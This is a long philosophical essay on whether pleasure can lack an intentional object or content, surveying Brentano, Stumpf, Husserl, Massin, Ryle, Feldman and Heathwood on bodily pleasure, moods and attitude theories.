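# Whether pleasure can exist without intentional content

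## What it means for pleasure to have an object

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether every pleasure has to be about something. A woman who is pleased that her brother has written after a long silence can say what pleases her. If she wakes up cheerful another day, she may be unable to say what she is cheerful about. Her cheerfulness may be about something she cannot name, or about nothing.

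In the nineteenth century, Franz Brentano argued that every mental state, including pleasure, is directed at something beyond itself, while the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton denied this of feelings. The dispute bears on theories of consciousness because many philosophers now hold that what an experience represents determines how it feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), no such theory can be correct if some pleasant moods are conscious but represent nothing. The dispute also bears on whether a mind could contain nothing but bliss, as the idea of orgasmium presupposes. Orgasmium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible and nothing else.

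### What counts as a pleasure

*The Nature of Pleasantness* (Massin 2008) distinguishes a narrow use of the word "pleasure" from a wide one. In the narrow use, pleasure is one good feeling among others, distinct from joy, pride or a good mood. Massin suggests that it amounts to bodily pleasure, the kind people feel in part of the body when they step into a hot bath or stretch. In the wide use, all of these feelings are pleasures. The Stanford Encyclopedia also adopts the wide use, counting as pleasure "the affective positivity of all joy, gladness, liking, and enjoyment". The wide use is better here because the narrow one would exclude the cheerful woman's mood by definition, whether or not it was about something.

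A pleasure is any experience, or any aspect of an experience, that feels good. Massin notes that journeys and evenings are pleasant only in a different sense, since what feels good is the traveller's experience of the journey. A person can also be pleased, in a thin sense, without feeling anything. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer describe someone who is pleased to read that bednets have saved children from malaria but feels no warm glow. Under this definition, that does not count as a pleasure. Theories of pleasure disagree about what feeling good consists in, and the definition leaves that question open.

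The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as the way blue looks or an itch feels. Its *valence* is its pleasantness or unpleasantness. Many experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and psychologists still dispute whether feeling good and feeling bad are opposite ends of one scale or two separate quantities that can be present together.

### Objects and contents

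The *intentional object* of a mental state is what the state is about. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". In *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods*, Kind (2013) traces the term to a Latin verb for aiming, as with a bow. In her example, she sees a can of Diet Coke on her desk, believes that it is half full and wants a sip from it. These three different states have the same object.

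The object of a pleasure need not exist. Kind points out that a belief that Vulcan is a planet is about Vulcan, though there is no such planet. Similarly, Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, and he could delight in his supposed discovery even though squaring the circle is mathematically impossible.

*Intentional content* is what a state represents, and it is usually more than an object. The object of the belief about the can is the can, but its content is that the can is half full. On some views, content need not include an object. In *Intentionalism about moods*, Mendelovici (2013) observes that the idea of a cat can cross someone's mind without her thinking that anything is a cat. She proposes that some moods are similar. Joy at a new pet represents the pet as having some good quality, while a sudden elation represents that quality without attributing it to anything. She contrasts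 this with colour, because she thinks nobody can experience blue without experiencing something as blue. If her proposal is even intelligible, a pleasure could have content without an object.

Writers on moods often observe that moods are typically not about anything in particular and conclude that they have no intentionality. Kind quotes several who do this, including John Searle. They overlook the possibility that a mood about nothing in particular is still about the world in general, as when everything looks wonderful. And even a mood with no object at all might represent a bare property.

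The gap also separates two doctrines with similar names. *Intentionalism*, also called representationalism, holds that the content of any experience fixes its phenomenal character or is identical to it. *Hedonic intentionalism* is about pleasure alone. Massin's later *The Intentionality of Pleasures and other Feelings, a Brentanian Approach* (2012) defines and defends it as the claim that all pleasures, including bodily ones, have objects distinct from themselves. A philosopher can hold either doctrine without the other. Mendelovici is an intentionalist who accepts that some elated moods have no object. Kind grants that moods have intentional content but denies that this content is enough to determine how they feel. Someone who extended her position to every pleasure, and held that each has an object, would be a hedonic intentionalist but not an intentionalist.

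### Objects and causes

The object of a pleasure can differ from its cause. Suppose the cheerful woman drank two cups of strong coffee before her friend called. The coffee may well explain her mood, but the mood is not about the coffee, which she may have forgotten. If she had been savouring the coffee, it would have been both the cause and the object of her pleasure. A pleasure can also have an object that did not cause it. Hobbes delighted in a squared circle, but no such thing exists, so it cannot have caused his delight, which came from a mistake in geometry.

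People use the word "about" for a mood's cause as well as for its object. Kind observes that when people call someone grumpy about having lost a football match, they may mean only that the loss made her grumpy, and she may then be no more grumpy at the match than at anything else. *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (Buscicchi and van der Deijl, 2023) gives the case of a psychoanalyst who tells a patient that his depression is about his relationship with his mother, and who may mean that the relationship caused it. The philosophers Grzankowski and Textor likewise say that a particular thing can cause a mood without being its object.

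In ordinary speech, a rough test of whether a mental state has an object is to ask what it is about. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer from someone who says he is cheerful, but not from someone who says he has a belief. Buscicchi and van der Deijl, like Searle before them, use this test. They apply it to an invented character, Emily, who has felt low through weeks of gloomy weather and wakes one Saturday feeling much better. Nothing has happened, and she does not seem to be cheerful about anything.

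The test provides some evidence, but not much. People do not always know the objects of their feelings. Kind mentions being woken by a strange noise at night and feeling afraid without quite knowing of what. An object might also be something nobody would think to mention. On Michael Tye's account, for example, moods concern changes in the body's equilibrium, though *I Don't Feel like That* (Cassaghi 2024) counts this account among the less popular ones. So Emily's "nothing" shows that no object is apparent to her, but it would take a further argument to show that there is none.

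Grammar is also poor evidence that pleasure must have an object. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle noted that "enjoy" is a transitive verb and concluded that enjoyment cannot exist on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure* contains a good reply. English hosts of earlier centuries told their guests to rejoice and make merry, and neither verb implied that there was something to rejoice or make merry about. Similarly, the Psalms mention wine that makes glad the heart of man, but the gladness need not be about the wine. If Ryle had started from "make merry", he could have reached the opposite conclusion by the same method.

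### Objectless, contentless and isolated pleasure

Discussions of pleasures "about nothing" conflate three claims, and much of the confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

- An *objectless* pleasure is not about any object, though it may still represent a property.
- A *contentless* pleasure represents nothing at all, not even a property.
- An *isolated* pleasure occurs in a mind that has no other experience.

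A contentless pleasure must be objectless, because a state that represents nothing cannot be about a particular thing or about the world in general. But an objectless pleasure can still have content, if Mendelovici is right about elation. A pleasure that lacks an object or content can also occur alongside other states that have both, as Emily's Saturday shows. Suppose her cheerfulness has no object, or even that it represents nothing at all. She still sees light through the curtains, feels the sheets and remembers what day it is.

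The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought it logically necessary that pleasantness belong to an experience that also has other qualities. Pleasantness may be like the tempo of a tune, which represents nothing yet can't exist without notes. If so, every pleasure could lack intentional content, even though pleasantness could never occur without other qualities of experience.

A pleasure that occurs without any other experience can still have content. One can describe a mind whose only experience is that everything is wonderful. That experience has content and, on some accounts, a very large object. The description fails only if the pleasure must be about a second experience, as it would if all pleasure consisted in enjoying a separate sensation, such as warmth. An isolated pleasure also raises the question of who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes suggest that an isolated experience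 might be a pleasure on its own on a Buddhist or Humean view, which requires no subject beyond the experiences themselves.

These differences affect how to interpret evidence. Buscicchi and van der Deijl cite meditators who report bliss in a state without thoughts or wants. If the reports are accurate, they count against theories on which pleasure requires a thought or a want. But a mind without thoughts or wants may still contain bodily sensation or a sense of time passing, so the reports don't establish that pleasure can occur in isolation.

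### Four strengths of "can"

The question of whether a pleasure can lack an object, lack content, or occur by itself has at least four readings, which require different evidence.

The least speculative question is whether human beings ever feel pleasure without intentional content. The relevant evidence includes reports of moods and meditation, experiments, and clinical cases. One well-established instance would show that they do, but failing to find one would show little, because there may be states that people could enter but so far have not.

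The next question is whether this is *psychologically possible*, that is, whether the laws governing minds like ours permit it. The useful evidence here concerns mechanisms. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the brain may process pleasantness separately from its representations of things, as it does colour, and join them afterwards. If so, the joining could presumably fail, leaving pleasantness without an object. This would not show that pleasantness could survive if everything else in the mind were removed, since the systems that produce it may depend on the rest of the brain working.

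Something is *metaphysically possible* if it could exist in some kind of world, whatever that world's laws and whatever kinds of mind it contains. Whether pleasure without an object is possible in this sense depends on what pleasure is. If having a pleasure just is liking something, then no mind, however strange, could have a pleasure without liking something. Orgasmium would not have to resemble a human brain, so facts about human psychology constrain it less than facts about the nature of pleasure do.

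Finally, a thing is *conceivable* if one can describe it fully without contradiction. Philosophers test this with thought experiments and conceptual analysis, but these methods are fallible. Hobbes, for example, presumably thought he was conceiving of a squared circle. Many philosophers also think that a coherent description can fail to pick out a real possibility. The standard example is water without hydrogen. The everyday concept of water doesn't rule it out, but water is H2O, so any liquid without hydrogen would be something else. Similarly, if pleasure turned out to be a kind of representation, a person could imagine pleasure without content even though it cannot exist.

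Whatever happens is psychologically possible, and whatever is psychologically possible is metaphysically possible, but the reverse inferences fail. Some philosophers look for a contradiction in the idea of pleasure without an object, because a contradiction would rule it out at every level. Massin argues that a feeling that presented only itself would be circular and empty, with nothing in it to distinguish a pleasure from a pain or a tickle. If he is right, anyone who reports such a feeling has misdescribed it. Buscicchi and van der Deijl start from the reports instead. The attitude theories they criticise imply that pleasure in a mind cleared of thoughts is conceptually impossible, and they think so strong a claim should give way, or at least bear the burden of proof, when many people report the experience. Neither kind of evidence automatically outweighs the other, since a meditator can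 overlook a faint thought and a philosopher can overlook a gap in an argument.

### Three families of theory

How much weight a report or an argument deserves depends partly on what makes an experience a pleasure, and theories of this fall into three broad groups.

According to *attitude theories*, an experience is a pleasure because its subject likes, wants or enjoys something. Fred Feldman, for example, explains all pleasure through the attitude of taking pleasure in a state of affairs.

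According to *felt-quality theories*, also called hedonic phenomenalism, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Their defenders disagree about whether pleasure is a distinctive feeling or a tone that many different feelings share.

*Representational theories* hold that an experience is a pleasure because of what it represents. René Descartes took pleasure to be the awareness of some perfection of one's own, and Timothy Schroeder takes it to represent a net increase in the satisfaction of one's desires.

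## Brentano and his opponents on bodily pleasure

Someone who enjoys a novel can easily tell her enjoyment from the novel, but in a hot bath she may be unable to say which part of the warm, loosening feeling in her arms and legs is the enjoying and which part is the thing she enjoys. Hedonic intentionalists need to explain what the object of her pleasure is. Brentano, their leading figure, saw this difficulty. *The Intentionality of Pleasures and other Feelings, a Brentanian Approach* quotes an 1874 passage in which he admits that a person with a burn may seem to feel only pain, with no sensation of warmth for the pain to be about.

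Bodily pleasures also seem to have a location in the body. When wind cools a hot face, the pleasant feeling is on the face, and when a hairdresser washes someone's hair, it is on the scalp. Attitudes don't seem to have a location. Massin observes that it hardly makes sense to ask how far someone's enjoyment of a discussion is from their dislike of Brahms. A pleasure on the scalp therefore seems more like an itch than like an attitude such as liking.

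Because of these two facts, many philosophers are drawn to a compromise that Massin calls *hedonic dualism*, the view that pleasures of the mind, such as the pleasure of solving a puzzle, have objects but pleasures of the body do not. A dualist still has to explain what a bodily pleasure is. Hamilton thought it was a feeling with no object beyond itself. Carl Stumpf, a pupil of Brentano's, thought it was a quality that people sense, like a colour or a tone. Brentano disagreed with both and held that bodily pleasure is an act of the mind, a kind of loving, directed at a quality that a person senses in some part of her body.

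### Hamilton's feelings and the empty loop

According to Hamilton, a person in pleasure or pain does not contemplate her own state as an object. She and the state are, so to speak, fused, and the feeling is "subjectively subjective". He took the idea from Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher whose works he edited. Reid noted that "I feel a pain" has the same grammar as "I see a tree", but a tree is distinct from the seeing of it, whereas "feeling a pain signifies no more than being pained". It is unclear whether Hamilton meant this to cover all pleasures, since he also spoke well of the theory that pleasure is the perception of some perfection in oneself. Massin suggests that he may have reserved that theory for pleasures of the mind.

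Brentano answered that Hamilton's phrase "subjectively subjective" contradicts itself, because there is no subject without an object. Massin rightly finds this too quick, since it refutes the phrase but not Hamilton's view. He restates the view so that a pleasure has itself as its object. Brentano could hardly deny that something can be its own object, because he thought every mental act was. On his theory, when someone hears a sound, the sound is the *primary object* of her hearing, and the hearing is its own *secondary object*. This lets her be aware of hearing without a second act to observe the first.

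So Massin needs a better argument. He constructs a dilemma about what a feeling that presents only itself could contain, and he calls the argument Brentanian in spirit, though Brentano never stated it.

The first possibility is that the feeling only presents itself. What it presents is then just a presenting, which in turn presents just a presenting, and so on. Massin calls such a feeling an empty loop and doubts that any feeling is like that. A worse problem is that a pain or a tickle that presented only itself would be the same loop, and so would feel no different from a pleasure.

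Suppose instead that the feeling contains something more, which Massin calls its material part. In a tickle, this might be the ticklish quality. If the feeling does not present this material, no one is aware of it, and pleasure and pain would again feel the same. If it does, one part of the feeling presents another, so the feeling has the act-object structure that Hamilton set out to deny.

The first half of the dilemma works. "This sentence is true" refers to itself and gives a reader nothing to check. "This sentence has five words" also refers to itself, but a reader can count the words and confirm it. Self-reference is empty only when the thing referring to itself has no other features. A pleasure that presents itself must therefore have some other quality too, and a defender of Hamilton should admit this and take the second option.

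The second half of the argument proves less than Massin needs. The five-word sentence is still about itself, and its length is a feature of it, not a second thing it refers to. If a pleasure has its quality in the same way, it can present itself as having that quality without having an object distinct from itself. Massin gets a distinct object by treating the quality as one part of the feeling and claiming that another part is directed at it. But a feeling may have a quality the way a coin has a shape, and a coin's shape is not one of its pieces. A pleasure of this sort would have content, since it presents a quality, but no object beyond itself, a conclusion Hamilton could accept.

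The dilemma also assumes that people can feel only what is presented to them. Without this assumption, there would be no reason to deny that unpresented material affects how a feeling feels. Edmund Husserl, who studied under Brentano and founded phenomenology, rejected it. In *Affectivité et sensorialité*, a recent defence of Husserl against Brentano, Koç quotes Husserl as saying that equating living through something with representing it is among the worst falsifications of concepts in philosophy. Koç holds that someone in pleasure is *intransitively* conscious of it, meaning that the pleasure is conscious without her perceiving it or reflecting on it.

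Husserl's evidence comes from what people find when they begin to attend to an experience. For example, a man enjoying reasoning that is going well may notice his joy and find that it was already under way. This is plausible, and it shows that joy can be conscious before anyone reflects on it. It does not settle the dispute with Brentano, who agreed that people are aware of their mental acts without reflecting on them and explained this by saying that each act presents itself. But Massin's argument works only if Brentano's explanation is right, and he assumes that it is when he sets up the dilemma.

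Hamilton's words fit Husserl's view better than Massin's restatement does. Hamilton denied that the mind presents a feeling to itself, and Reid's "being pained" does not involve presenting anything. The dilemma is a good argument against pleasures that are nothing but their own objects, though Hamilton may never have believed in those. Massin would need a further argument to rule out a pleasure that someone simply undergoes, which has its own quality but involves no presenting.

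### Stumpf, Husserl and Scheler on sensations that feel good

Stumpf agreed with Brentano that joy is about something. A woman overjoyed by a letter, for example, is in a state directed at a fact, or what she judges to be one. But Stumpf thought that a pleasant taste pleases without any judgement in between. Fisette, in *Mixed Feelings*, quotes Stumpf's list of such *Gefühlsempfindungen*, or feeling-sensations. It includes bodily pains, the general sense of bodily well-being, the pleasant component of a tickle, sexual feelings, and the agreeable or disagreeable side of temperatures, smells, tastes, tones and colours. Massin prefers the name *algedonic sensations*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

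"Sensation" here means what a person senses, as opposed to her sensing of it. Stumpf classed bodily pleasure with qualities such as blue and middle C, rather than with acts such as seeing and hearing. Blue is not about anything, so if the pleasure someone feels on her scalp is like blue, it is not about anything either. But she still senses it, and Massin takes this sensing to be an act whose object is the quality. If "pleasure" means the quality, then on Stumpf's view it has no object, but if it means the experience of sensing the quality, it does.

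Stumpf's best argument was that bodily pleasure and pain have locations, as the things people see and touch do, whereas mental acts do not. A doctor can ask a patient whether the pain is in her tooth or her head, but cannot ask where her anger is. Stumpf inferred that bodily pleasure and pain are among the things people sense. He also wrote about a musician who could no longer enjoy music although his hearing was largely unaffected. Stumpf argued that someone who no longer finds the notes agreeable will stop responding emotionally to music in general, and he concluded that emotion depends on sensory feelings. One case is weak support for such a general claim. Sensory pleasure and emotional response would also disappear together if both depended on a single capacity for enjoyment, as one might expect on Brentano's view.

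Husserl had already defended a similar position in section 15 of the fifth of his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). He dedicated the work to Stumpf, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Stumpf*. Massin leaves open which of them had the idea first. Fisette thinks Stumpf learned from Husserl, and notes that Stumpf later conceded he had failed to mention Husserl's discussion of the subject.

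Husserl separated feeling-acts, such as joy and anger, from feeling-sensations, such as the pain of a burn. Like Brentano, he insisted that feeling-acts are directed at objects. He argued that joy is directed at a happy event and could not exist otherwise, so it is not just the thought of the event with a feeling attached by association. Feeling-sensations, by contrast, are raw material for interpretation. Someone who touches a hot pan feels the pain before she takes it as a sign of anything, and it blends with her other bodily sensations so that it seems to be in her finger. If she then interprets the sensation, it helps present an object to her. But Koç stresses that, on Husserl's view, people can also be conscious of sensations that present nothing. A bodily pleasure of that kind would have neither content nor an object, which makes Husserl's position more radical than Stumpf's.

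One of Husserl's arguments was based on the fact that pleasures can be more or less intense, as tones can be more or less loud. He thought that only sensory contents, not acts, have intensity, so he classed bodily pleasure with the contents. But joy also seems to come in degrees, and Husserl considered joy an act. He would have to say that the intensity of a joy belongs to the sensations that come with it. Brentano could interpret the same facts differently because he attributed intensity to acts.

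Max Scheler, a later phenomenologist, also took bodily pleasures to be qualities that people sense, but he thought their goodness was part of what they are. He therefore considered them sensory values, whereas Stumpf and Husserl considered them natural qualities, like red. Massin adds that "dualist" understates Scheler's position, because Scheler recognised four basic forms of feeling. Feldman holds a similar view, except that he thinks bodily pleasures have nothing in common beyond the fact that people take pleasure in them.

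### The charge of splitting pleasure in two

Brentano and Stumpf argued about bodily pleasure from 1899 until Brentano died in 1917, and for some of that time Stumpf did not realise how far apart they were. Fisette (2009), in *Love and Hate*, recounts that Brentano sent a bitter letter when he received Stumpf's first paper on emotions, and that Stumpf replied by playing down the difference. In 1907 Stumpf published a theory of sensory feelings that he believed Brentano shared. Brentano corrected him in a long footnote the same year. He complained that Stumpf had left sensory pleasure and pleasure of the mind with nothing in common, when he thought their common character was beyond doubt.

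In his 1916 reply, Stumpf admitted that he had misunderstood Brentano's position, and he accepted the substance of the charge. He held that emotions are mental acts, that sensory pleasures are things people sense, and that the two differ in kind. He still thought they were connected, because nobody could enjoy music aesthetically without some sensory pleasure in it.

Dualists usually also hold that bodily pleasures are the objects of mental pleasures, so that a bather has a pleasant sensation and is pleased to have it. They disagree about how strong the connection is. Feldman thinks it is metaphysically necessary and Stumpf thought it psychologically necessary, while Scheler thought it was fitting to enjoy sensory pleasures because they are good. Massin replies that no such connection answers Brentano, because things can go together without being of the same kind, like keys and locks. If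 bodily and mental pleasures are both pleasures, they should be alike in some respect.

If bodily and mental pleasure are unrelated, the division affects every theory that mentions pleasure. Hedonists about value believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and part of their theory's appeal is that it recognises only one good. With two unrelated kinds of pleasure, they would have two. Psychological hedonists, who think that pleasure is the only thing people desire for its own sake, would likewise have to say that people desire two quite different things. Massin finds a similar problem with emotions. Delight at tasting something delicious is a positive emotion because it involves bodily pleasure, while pride is positive because it involves mental pleasure. For a dualist, these are unrelated senses of "positive", so delight has no more in common with pride than with shame. This makes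 it odd that people, other things being equal, prefer both delight and pride to shame.

The problem for hedonism should worry only hedonists, since anyone who already believes that knowledge or friendship is good in itself can easily accept another good. The argument from preference is better, because the regularity needs explaining whatever one thinks about value. But it supports Brentano only if having an object is the one thing that all pleasures could share. They might share a way of feeling, or a value, since Scheler's sensory pleasures are good and so, presumably, is joy. Massin, in *On pleasures*, defines a pleasure as a mental episode with a certain kind of value. He adds separately that the episode must have an object, because "mental episode" would otherwise cover two fundamentally different things, which might have only the word "mental" in common. If so, a unified account of pleasure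 does not require every pleasure to have an object, although a unified account of the mind does.

Some philosophers accept the split and think that ordinary language obscures it. Koç thinks that bodily pleasure and liking have nothing in common as affective phenomena, and that it is a mistake to call joy a "pleasure of the mind". Georg Katkov, a later follower of Brentano's, drew the opposite conclusion from language. According to Fisette, he held that people call a sensed quality a pleasure only because of their attitude towards it, just as they call something "the feared" or "the hoped for". But his main premise was that every conscious state is intentional, which Husserl denied.

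### Tingles and thrills as objects

Massin agrees with Stumpf that the usual list of colours, sounds, tastes, smells, pressures and temperatures leaves out a class of bodily sensations, such as tingles, thrills, shivers, prickles, hunger, pins and needles and the feeling of a stretched muscle. But he thinks Stumpf was wrong to call some of these sensations pleasures, because they are what bodily pleasures are about. On Massin's account, a person enjoys a thrill in her neck in the same sense that she enjoys a novel, so bodily and other pleasures differ only in their objects.

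Brentano had proposed much the same in 1874, before Stumpf. He said that someone whose foot hurts has an idea of a place in her body and of a quality there, comparable to a colour or a sound, and that her feeling about the quality is something further.

The proposal explains why bodily pleasures seem to have a location. The tingle is on the scalp, and people place the pleasure there too, although it has no location, because they confuse it with the tingle. Massin then has to explain this confusion, since hardly anyone confuses hearing with a sound. Brentano suggested two explanations. One was that people use the word "pain" for both the quality and the feeling about it. Massin replies that a man may call his trophy his pride without confusing it with the emotion, and that people probably use one word for pain because they already confuse the two. Brentano's other suggestion was that a tingle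 usually accompanies a plainer sensation, such as pressure, and blends with it. When the pressure stops, the person believes she has a feeling with no underlying sensation. Massin objects that the reverse ought to happen, because a tingle should be easier to notice on its own.

Massin's own explanation is that bodily pleasures seem to lack objects because their objects do not appear at a distance. People think of directedness on the model of sight, and someone looking at the moon can see that it is far away. There is no such gap between her and a thrill in her neck. He compares this to touch, which usually involves no gap either and which some philosophers have also taken to lack objects.

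This would explain how people could overlook an object, but it gives no reason to think there is one. If Stumpf was right that the pleasant tingle is a single thing, people find only one thing because there is only one. The explanation also fits taste badly, since people readily distinguish the flavour of coffee from their liking for it, even though the flavour is in the mouth and not at a distance. They can do so because the flavour may stay the same while the liking fades. Perhaps people notice the object of a pleasure because it can remain when the pleasure has gone.

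Massin offers some evidence of this kind for bodily sensations, citing reports of people with anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, who feel an orgasm but do not enjoy it, and of people with pain asymbolia who feel pain but do not suffer from it. Here he departs from Brentano, who thought that nobody could sense such a quality without either loving or hating it. If the reports are accurate, the sensation and the enjoyment are distinct, and Stumpf was wrong to treat them as the same thing. The reports do not show that the enjoyment, when it occurs, is directed at the sensation, because it might instead be a second feeling that accompanies the sensation, or a tone that the sensation usually has. Either of these could be missing in anhedonia while the orgasm is still felt.

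Koç uses masochism to test theories of bodily pleasure. He argues that Husserl can explain a pleasant pain, because a person can feel an unpleasant sensation and still respond to it favourably. Brentano, who took pain to be a negative attitude, has to treat masochism as a moral error. Massin defends a different version of hedonic intentionalism, which avoids this objection by denying that pain is the opposite of pleasure. He calls the opposite of pleasure *unpleasure*. On his view, pain is a quality that people sense in their bodies, usually with unpleasure, and a masochist takes pleasure in it.

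The same distinction allows Massin to leave pains where people feel them, in the tooth or the foot. But he denies that pleasures are located in the body, and a dualist may object that this revises common sense as much as splitting pleasure in two does. Massin answers that people speak of having a pain in the foot, while "a pleasure in the foot" sounds odd. It does, but earlier in the same paper he says it is natural to describe bodily pleasures as located in parts of the body. His view therefore departs from common sense here, though probably less than the dualist's does.

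### Brentano's later view

By 1907 Brentano had moved away from the position Massin recommends. He now thought that seeing and hearing contain no pleasure of their own, although lively pleasures often accompany them. He assigned sensory pleasure instead to a single broad sense covering touch, temperature, taste, smell and the algedonic qualities. He also now held that such pleasure is always directed at the act of sensing and never at the quality sensed, so that a bather, for example, takes pleasure in feeling the warmth rather than in the warmth itself.

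Brentano's view that pleasure is directed at acts of sensing fits some ordinary talk, as when people say they enjoy listening to Purcell or looking at the Alps. Stumpf saw no reason to limit enjoyment to such acts, because people can enjoy colours as well as seeing them. He also complained that Brentano's doctrine puts the scent of a flower inside two sets of brackets, one for the act of smelling and another for the pleasure directed at that act.

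Massin argues that Brentano's own theory of the mind rules out such pleasures. Brentano held that when the bather enjoys feeling the warmth, the act of feeling is directed at the warmth as its primary object and lovingly at itself as its secondary object. He did not treat the enjoyment as a separate act directed at the feeling, because he did not allow one act to have another as its primary object. He also counted loving as one of three ways in which a mind can be directed at something, along with presenting and judging, and required each of them to have a primary object. The presenting has the warmth as its primary object, but the loving has none, because Brentano denied that the bather's pleasure is in the warmth.

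This leaves Brentano with three claims that cannot all be true: every mental act has a primary object distinct from itself, no mental act is ever a primary object, and some pleasures are directed only at mental acts. Massin rejects the second, which allows listening to be the primary object of a listener's enjoyment, just as the music is the primary object of her listening.

Brentano might answer that the loving is not a separate act and needs no primary object of its own, because the only act is the feeling of warmth, which has the warmth as its object. Massin replies that a pleasure does not acquire an object by depending on something else that has one, and he appeals to Husserl's point that joy must itself be directed at the happy event. Massin is right about what hedonic intentionalism requires. But the view he sees Brentano drifting towards may be worth holding in its own right, even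 if it causes problems for the rest of Brentano's system. On that view, pleasure is a tone of an act of sensing. It has no object of its own, but it can occur only with an act that has one.

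## Pleasure as an attitude towards something

Brentano and Stumpf argued about what people find when they attend to their own experience. In the 1940s and 1950s, some British philosophers looked instead at the words people use for pleasure. Ryle's argument from the transitive verb "enjoy" is the best known example. Someone who said he was enjoying, but not enjoying anything, would seem not to have learned the word. Anthony Kenny and Bernard Williams argued similarly. If the argument works, pleasure has an object as a matter of meaning, and we can know this without examining any pleasures.

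### The verb "to enjoy"

The grammatical object of a verb need not be what a mental state is about. Reid made this point about "I feel a pain", and it also applies to "She enjoyed herself at the wedding". The object of "enjoyed" is "herself", but she was probably not thinking about herself.

The argument also covers too few cases, because cheerfulness is a pleasure and the word "cheerful" needs no object. Justin Gosling made a related complaint in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the debate Ryle had started neglected positive emotions and moods, which he considered the central cases of pleasure.

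A better argument starts from facts about enjoyment rather than just facts about a verb. In the 1960s Terence Penelhum distinguished enjoying something from being pleased that something is so. Wolfsdorf, in *Ancient and Contemporary Philosophical Conceptions of Pleasure*, illustrates the difference with an ice cream and a game of chess. Someone enjoys eating the ice cream only while she is eating it and it holds her attention. A chess player can be pleased that he made the winning move long after the game, provided that he knows or thinks he made it. So enjoyment depends on an activity or event and stops when that stops. But this doesn't show that enjoyment is about the activity or event. A limp also depends on walking and stops when the walking stops, but it isn't about the walking.

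Ryle's own account makes enjoyment more like the limp than like Brentano's loving. On his view, a man who enjoys digging is digging wholeheartedly, without having a further experience directed at the digging. Ryle compared the man's absorption to that of ink in blotting paper, and admitted that he could offer only such comparisons. He thought that enjoyment was a disposition and never an episode of conscious experience. So although he is the philosopher best known for the argument from grammar, he did not conclude that pleasure is an experience with an object.

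Few philosophers now accept that conclusion, but Ryle's reasons for denying that pleasure is a sensation have held up better. First, one can ask whether someone likes a tingle, but it is odd to ask whether she likes a pleasure. Second, a tingle may feel like an electric shock or come in waves, but enjoyment doesn't seem to. Third, a person can concentrate on a tingle, but if she concentrates on her enjoyment of a joke, the enjoyment stops. The third reason is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the effort of introspection may itself dampen a feeling, so that pleasure is easier to notice indirectly. The first reason is more important. If a person can like a tingle on Monday and dislike the same tingle on Tuesday, it is natural to think that Monday's pleasure consisted in liking it.

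### Taking pleasure in a state of affairs

Feldman built a general theory on this idea. He distinguishes *attitudinal pleasure* from *sensory pleasure*. A person takes attitudinal pleasure in a state of affairs when they enjoy it, or are glad or delighted that it is so. Feldman thinks this is an attitude, like belief, and need not involve any feeling. A sensation is a sensory pleasure when the person having it takes attitudinal pleasure, at that time, in the fact that they are having it. A review of Feldman's 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* stresses that the connection between the sensation and the attitude is contingent, so no sensation is a pleasure by its own nature.

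Suppose a woman steps into a shower and feels its warmth. On Feldman's theory, the warmth is a sensory pleasure because she is pleased to be feeling it. The object of her attitudinal pleasure is the state of affairs that she is feeling this warmth. If she stopped being pleased about it, the same warmth would no longer be a pleasure. Feldman adds that she must believe she is feeling it, though the belief may be in the background. In his example, a man can be pleased to be cutting tenons, the projecting parts of woodworking joints, without having the thought that he is cutting them at the front of his mind.

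Feldman explains sensory pleasure by appealing to an attitude, which accounts for how warmth, flavours and crossword puzzles can all give pleasure although they feel so different. It also allows for masochists, who take pleasure in sensations that most people would find painful. But Feldman doesn't explain the attitude itself in terms of anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a special attitude of pleasure may be no less mysterious than the special feeling it replaced.

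The encyclopedia also develops an objection first raised by Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman may enjoy riding with someone without enjoying the reflection that she is riding with him. If all pleasure is taken in states of affairs, both enjoyments seem to have the same object, namely that she is riding with him, and it is hard to see how she could have one without the other. Feldman might answer that the second enjoyment has a different object, namely that she is reflecting on the ride. The encyclopedia suggests more simply that people enjoy activities, and that riding and reflecting are two different activities. On this view enjoyment still has an object, but the object need not be a state of affairs, which brings the theory back towards Ryle's.

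### Wanting what one already has

Chris Heathwood tries to explain attitudinal pleasure by means of desire. By "desire" he means favouring something, or giving it "a mental 'thumbs up'", and an *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defines being pleased that something is so, and Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, defines sensory pleasure. In slightly simplified wording, the definitions are:

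- At time *t*, a person is intrinsically pleased that *p* if and only if, at *t*, she believes that *p* and intrinsically desires that *p*.
- A sensation occurring at time *t* is a sensory pleasure at *t* if and only if the one who has it intrinsically desires, at *t* and of that very sensation, that it be occurring then.

Heathwood adds the restrictions in the second definition to exclude particular cases. First, the desire must be intrinsic. Someone cleaning a cut may want the alcohol to sting because the sting means it is working, but the sting is still painful. Second, the desire must be present along with the sensation. Heathwood once longed for a sugary cereal that he had loved as a child, but he found it far too sweet and no longer wanted the taste once he had it. Third, the desire must be about that particular sensation, which philosophers call a *de re* desire. A man might wish he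 were smelling roses without noticing that he already is, and he then desires a certain kind of smell but not the particular smell he has.

The woman in the shower meets these conditions if she feels the warmth and wants that feeling for its own sake. She need not have wanted it beforehand, just as Heathwood did not want a massage before his wife unexpectedly began one. If she stays under the water only to loosen a stiff neck, the warmth is not a pleasure. The first definition applies to a different pleasure she may have, such as being pleased that the boiler works again. She wanted it to work and now believes it does, and she could be pleased about this without feeling anything.

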